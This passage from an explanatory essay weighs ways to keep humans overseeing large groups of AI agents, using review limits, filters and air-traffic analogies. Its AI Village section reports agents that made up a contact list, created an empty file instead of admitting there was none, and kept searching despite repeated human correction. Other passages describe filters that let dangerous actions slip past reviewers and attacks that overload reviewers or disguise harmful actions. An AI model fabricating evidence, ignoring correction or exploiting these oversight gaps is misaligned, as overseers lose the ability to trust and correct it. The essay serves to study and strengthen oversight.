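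None of these measures work when the agents belong to unrelated operators. Reid and colleagues write that no single operator on the open internet can halt a failure that is spreading through shared services, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for trying.

Article 14 covers the people overseeing a particular system but does little to connect them with anyone else. A limit on swarm size could even make this breakdown more likely, because a warning has to cross more boundaries between groups if six groups of ten agents replace one group of 60.

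### What happens when the decision-maker is overloaded?

Manchester's duty officer had too much to do and no time to delegate. The best remedy in these proposals doesn't depend on the overloaded person asking for help. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum review load for each person. When requests exceed it, the software would have to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones, or bring in another reviewer.

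Suppose the payments company sets the limit at 50 requests an hour, and a fault pushes the 60 agents to a total of 80. If they all send requests at the same rate, pausing 23 of them brings the total back under 50. Pausing log readers does little harm, but the same rule would be dangerous for driverless taxis, which block the road when they stop.

Aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so air traffic control relies on spare people and simple backups. When one controller has too many aircraft, a supervisor can split the sector and give part of it to someone else. Many air traffic organisations also have a basic system that does just enough to land every aircraft safely if the main systems fail. The payments company could prepare something similar, such as a short manual procedure for its largest shops that works with every agent switched off.

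CASE would have the company solve the problem before deployment. One person can answer 60 requests an hour, and the agents take 6,000 actions an hour, so engineered support has to multiply that person's capacity by 100. A filter that refers only the 48 irreversible actions multiplies it by 125, which is enough on a normal day. If an outage doubles the irreversible actions to 96, the filter no longer multiplies capacity enough, and the company needs a second person on call before it may run the agents. Manchester's police carried on after exercises had shown them that their duty officer would be overloaded, a finding that CASE would have counted as a reason to stop.

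Requests per hour are only a rough measure of variety, the number of different kinds of trouble that can arise. Eighty requests might all come from one fault, and a single request about a problem nobody has seen before could take an hour. The company should therefore also track how many different problems are open at once.

Telukunta and colleagues point out that companies make oversight harder as they get better at launching agents. The number of pairs of agents that could affect each other grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, while the number of supervisors stays the same. Sixty agents form 1,770 pairs, and 120 form 7,140.

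The Singapore principle reduces people's workload by sending them only the most important decisions. But the intervention points depend on the action, not on how busy the person is. During an outage, more of the work is risky and irreversible, so people have more decisions to make when they are already short of time.

Davenport's limit of nine agents per person would reduce the load. The commander's five colleagues could supervise 45 agents, and the company would have to switch off the other 15. If 60 agents send 48 requests in a calm hour, each person would receive about seven from nine agents. But the limit would not have helped Manchester's officer, whose burden didn't come from subordinates.

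Article 14 lets a person override a system but doesn't limit how much that person has to watch. Telukunta and colleagues argue that a human in the loop is only "a compliance artifact" without engineered support.

### What if everyone has the wrong idea?

Reid and colleagues describe how four agents came to believe in a contact list that didn't exist. In mid-2025, the agents were organising an event together in the AI Village, a long-running public experiment. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 people and asked another agent to look it up. That agent created an empty file with a plausible name in their shared folder instead of pointing out that there was no list. Every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. The four agents searched for four days, although humans repeatedly told them that there was no such list. Each had wasted more than eight hours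 by the time someone stepped in to end the search.

As at Mann Gulch, people gave the right instruction, but it had no effect because it didn't fit what the group already believed. Four agents are well below Davenport's limit. A small group is easier for a person to follow, but its size doesn't help the agents notice a mistake they share.

Reid and colleagues suggest labelling every shared file with who created it and on what evidence, so that an empty file looks different from a real list. They also suggest using models from different companies, but the AI Village already did that and the false belief spread anyway. They reasonably conclude that none of their remedies is a clean fix.

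CASE has the same labels and describes how errors spread using *k*, the average number of further failures each failure causes. If *k* stays below 1, one initial failure leads on average to 1 / (1 − *k*) failures in all, which is 2 when *k* is 0.5 and 5 when it is 0.8. At 1 or above, the failures can keep spreading until something stops them. A company can lower *k* by dividing its agents into cells that don't share notes, but this also makes it harder for a true warning to spread.

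Under CASE, checks also become stricter when a situation looks unfamiliar, and agents lose freedom as they use up an allowance for mistakes. Suppose the payments company wants 99.9% of actions to be right. Its agents take 6,000 actions an hour, so the allowance is six mistakes an hour. The allowance works only if somebody notices the mistakes. If reviewers catch 39% of them, as in the experiment with Python tasks, the agents will have made about 15 before the count reaches six. When everyone shares the same misunderstanding, reviewers may catch none of the resulting mistakes.

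Earned autonomy has a similar weakness. At Mann Gulch, the smokejumpers' experience with ordinary fires misled them. Under the Singapore principle, an agent that has restarted databases safely 1,000 times has earned the freedom to do so without asking. But that record is little evidence that a restart is safe during a fault nobody has seen before. The intervention points would still stop the most dangerous steps, provided that the person deciding doesn't share the agents' mistake. It would be safer for agents to lose their earned freedom automatically whenever the diagnosis changes.

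Gaube and colleagues recognise that overseers must notice the relevant signs and interpret them correctly, and they suggest training, clear displays and feedback. Their systemic layer might reveal the error in the next week's data, but that would be too late for the people involved.

### What people have actually tried

The intervention points are already in commercial products. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks users to confirm actions with real-world consequences, requires them to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Amazon's agent service lets people approve an action or take over and change its details. The main weakness found in use is approval fatigue, which Anthropic and Perplexity have both described to the US government. Rules for granting and adjusting autonomy are less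 developed, and Bengio and colleagues say governance lags behind practice in that area.

The split between controllers and supervisors has by far the best record, because air traffic control already works that way. Oversight there almost never becomes impossible, according to Gaube and colleagues. But controllers are highly trained, regulators watch the industry closely, and a human pilot receives each instruction. The researchers tested their template by filling it in for air traffic control, hiring, insulin pumps and medical diagnosis. That exercise can reveal a missing rule but can't show how people behave in an emergency. They also warn that real-time oversight may not be feasible for systems of many agents, which would then need limits built in before deployment.

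Telukunta and colleagues report that they have run mechanisms like those they recommend at one of the largest US companies. Of the 62 documented failures of AI agents they examined, 51 involved problems at more than one level, such as an error by one agent that human supervisors then failed to catch. None of the 22 software tools they reviewed fully covered interactions between agents, and three covered them in part. They found no controls on interactions between agents in the deployments that 35 companies had publicly described.

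These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. AI models did the classifying, and one author settled the disagreements. Companies also don't publish all their safeguards, and the study counted a safeguard as missing if there was no public evidence of it. Even if the figures are right, they show that the framework describes real gaps, not that companies that adopt it have fewer accidents.

The cross-organisation framework has had the least opportunity to be tested, since the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted rarely connect agents deliberately, even inside one business. Some of its parts exist elsewhere. In a 2025 trial run by the payments network Swift, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns without sharing customers' data. Stock exchanges have long used circuit breakers that pause trading.

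Article 14 will be hard to judge even once it applies, because there is no agreed test of whether a company's oversight meets it. No country has tried a legal limit on swarms, and such a limit would first have to define a swarm. The 1,200 agents on the message board may not have counted as one on paper, because OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

### Can AI-assisted oversight exceed human limits?

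Supporters of AI-assisted oversight would say that Davenport's limit applies only to people working without help. One commander has directed a hundred robots with good software, and AI supervisors noticed nearly all the failing runs in the simulated shop. Telukunta and colleagues agree that human oversight without engineered support is bound to fail as the number of agents grows, and conclude that companies should build that support. On this view, the ten-agent limit doesn't justify banning swarms, just as pilots' need for instruments doesn't justify banning large aircraft.

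This is right about volume. A person who has time to read only a fiftieth of what 60 agents write can still read all of a good summary. Software also doesn't get tired.

But the CASE condition measures how much the support reduces people's workload, not whether it passes the right actions on to them. Suppose the agents take 6,000 actions in an hour, 30 of them dangerous, and the filter misses 17% of the dangerous ones, as Anthropic's two-stage check did in a small test. The condition would still be met, even though about five dangerous actions an hour would never reach a human reviewer, and even a well-rested reviewer can't catch actions they never see.

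It is also hard for people to tell how well the support is working. Leading AI developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and Bengio and colleagues warn that human operators may struggle to understand and verify the oversight system itself. Attackers could exploit this, and Google DeepMind researchers expect attacks that wear reviewers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions. People who rely on the support may also lose the skills they need to check it.

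A company can test its oversight against known conditions, as engineers test the instruments that pilots trust. Reid and colleagues also recommend planting known failures among the requests, and suggest reserving some decisions for people so that they stay in practice.

The payments company could use such tests to combine Davenport's limit with earned autonomy. Each person would start with nine agents and could take on more only while they and their software kept catching the planted mistakes. The tests should include mistakes that the agents and the AI checkers are both likely to make, and at least one session with the checkers switched off. If the catch rate fell at 15 agents, the limit for that person and that kind of work would be below 15.
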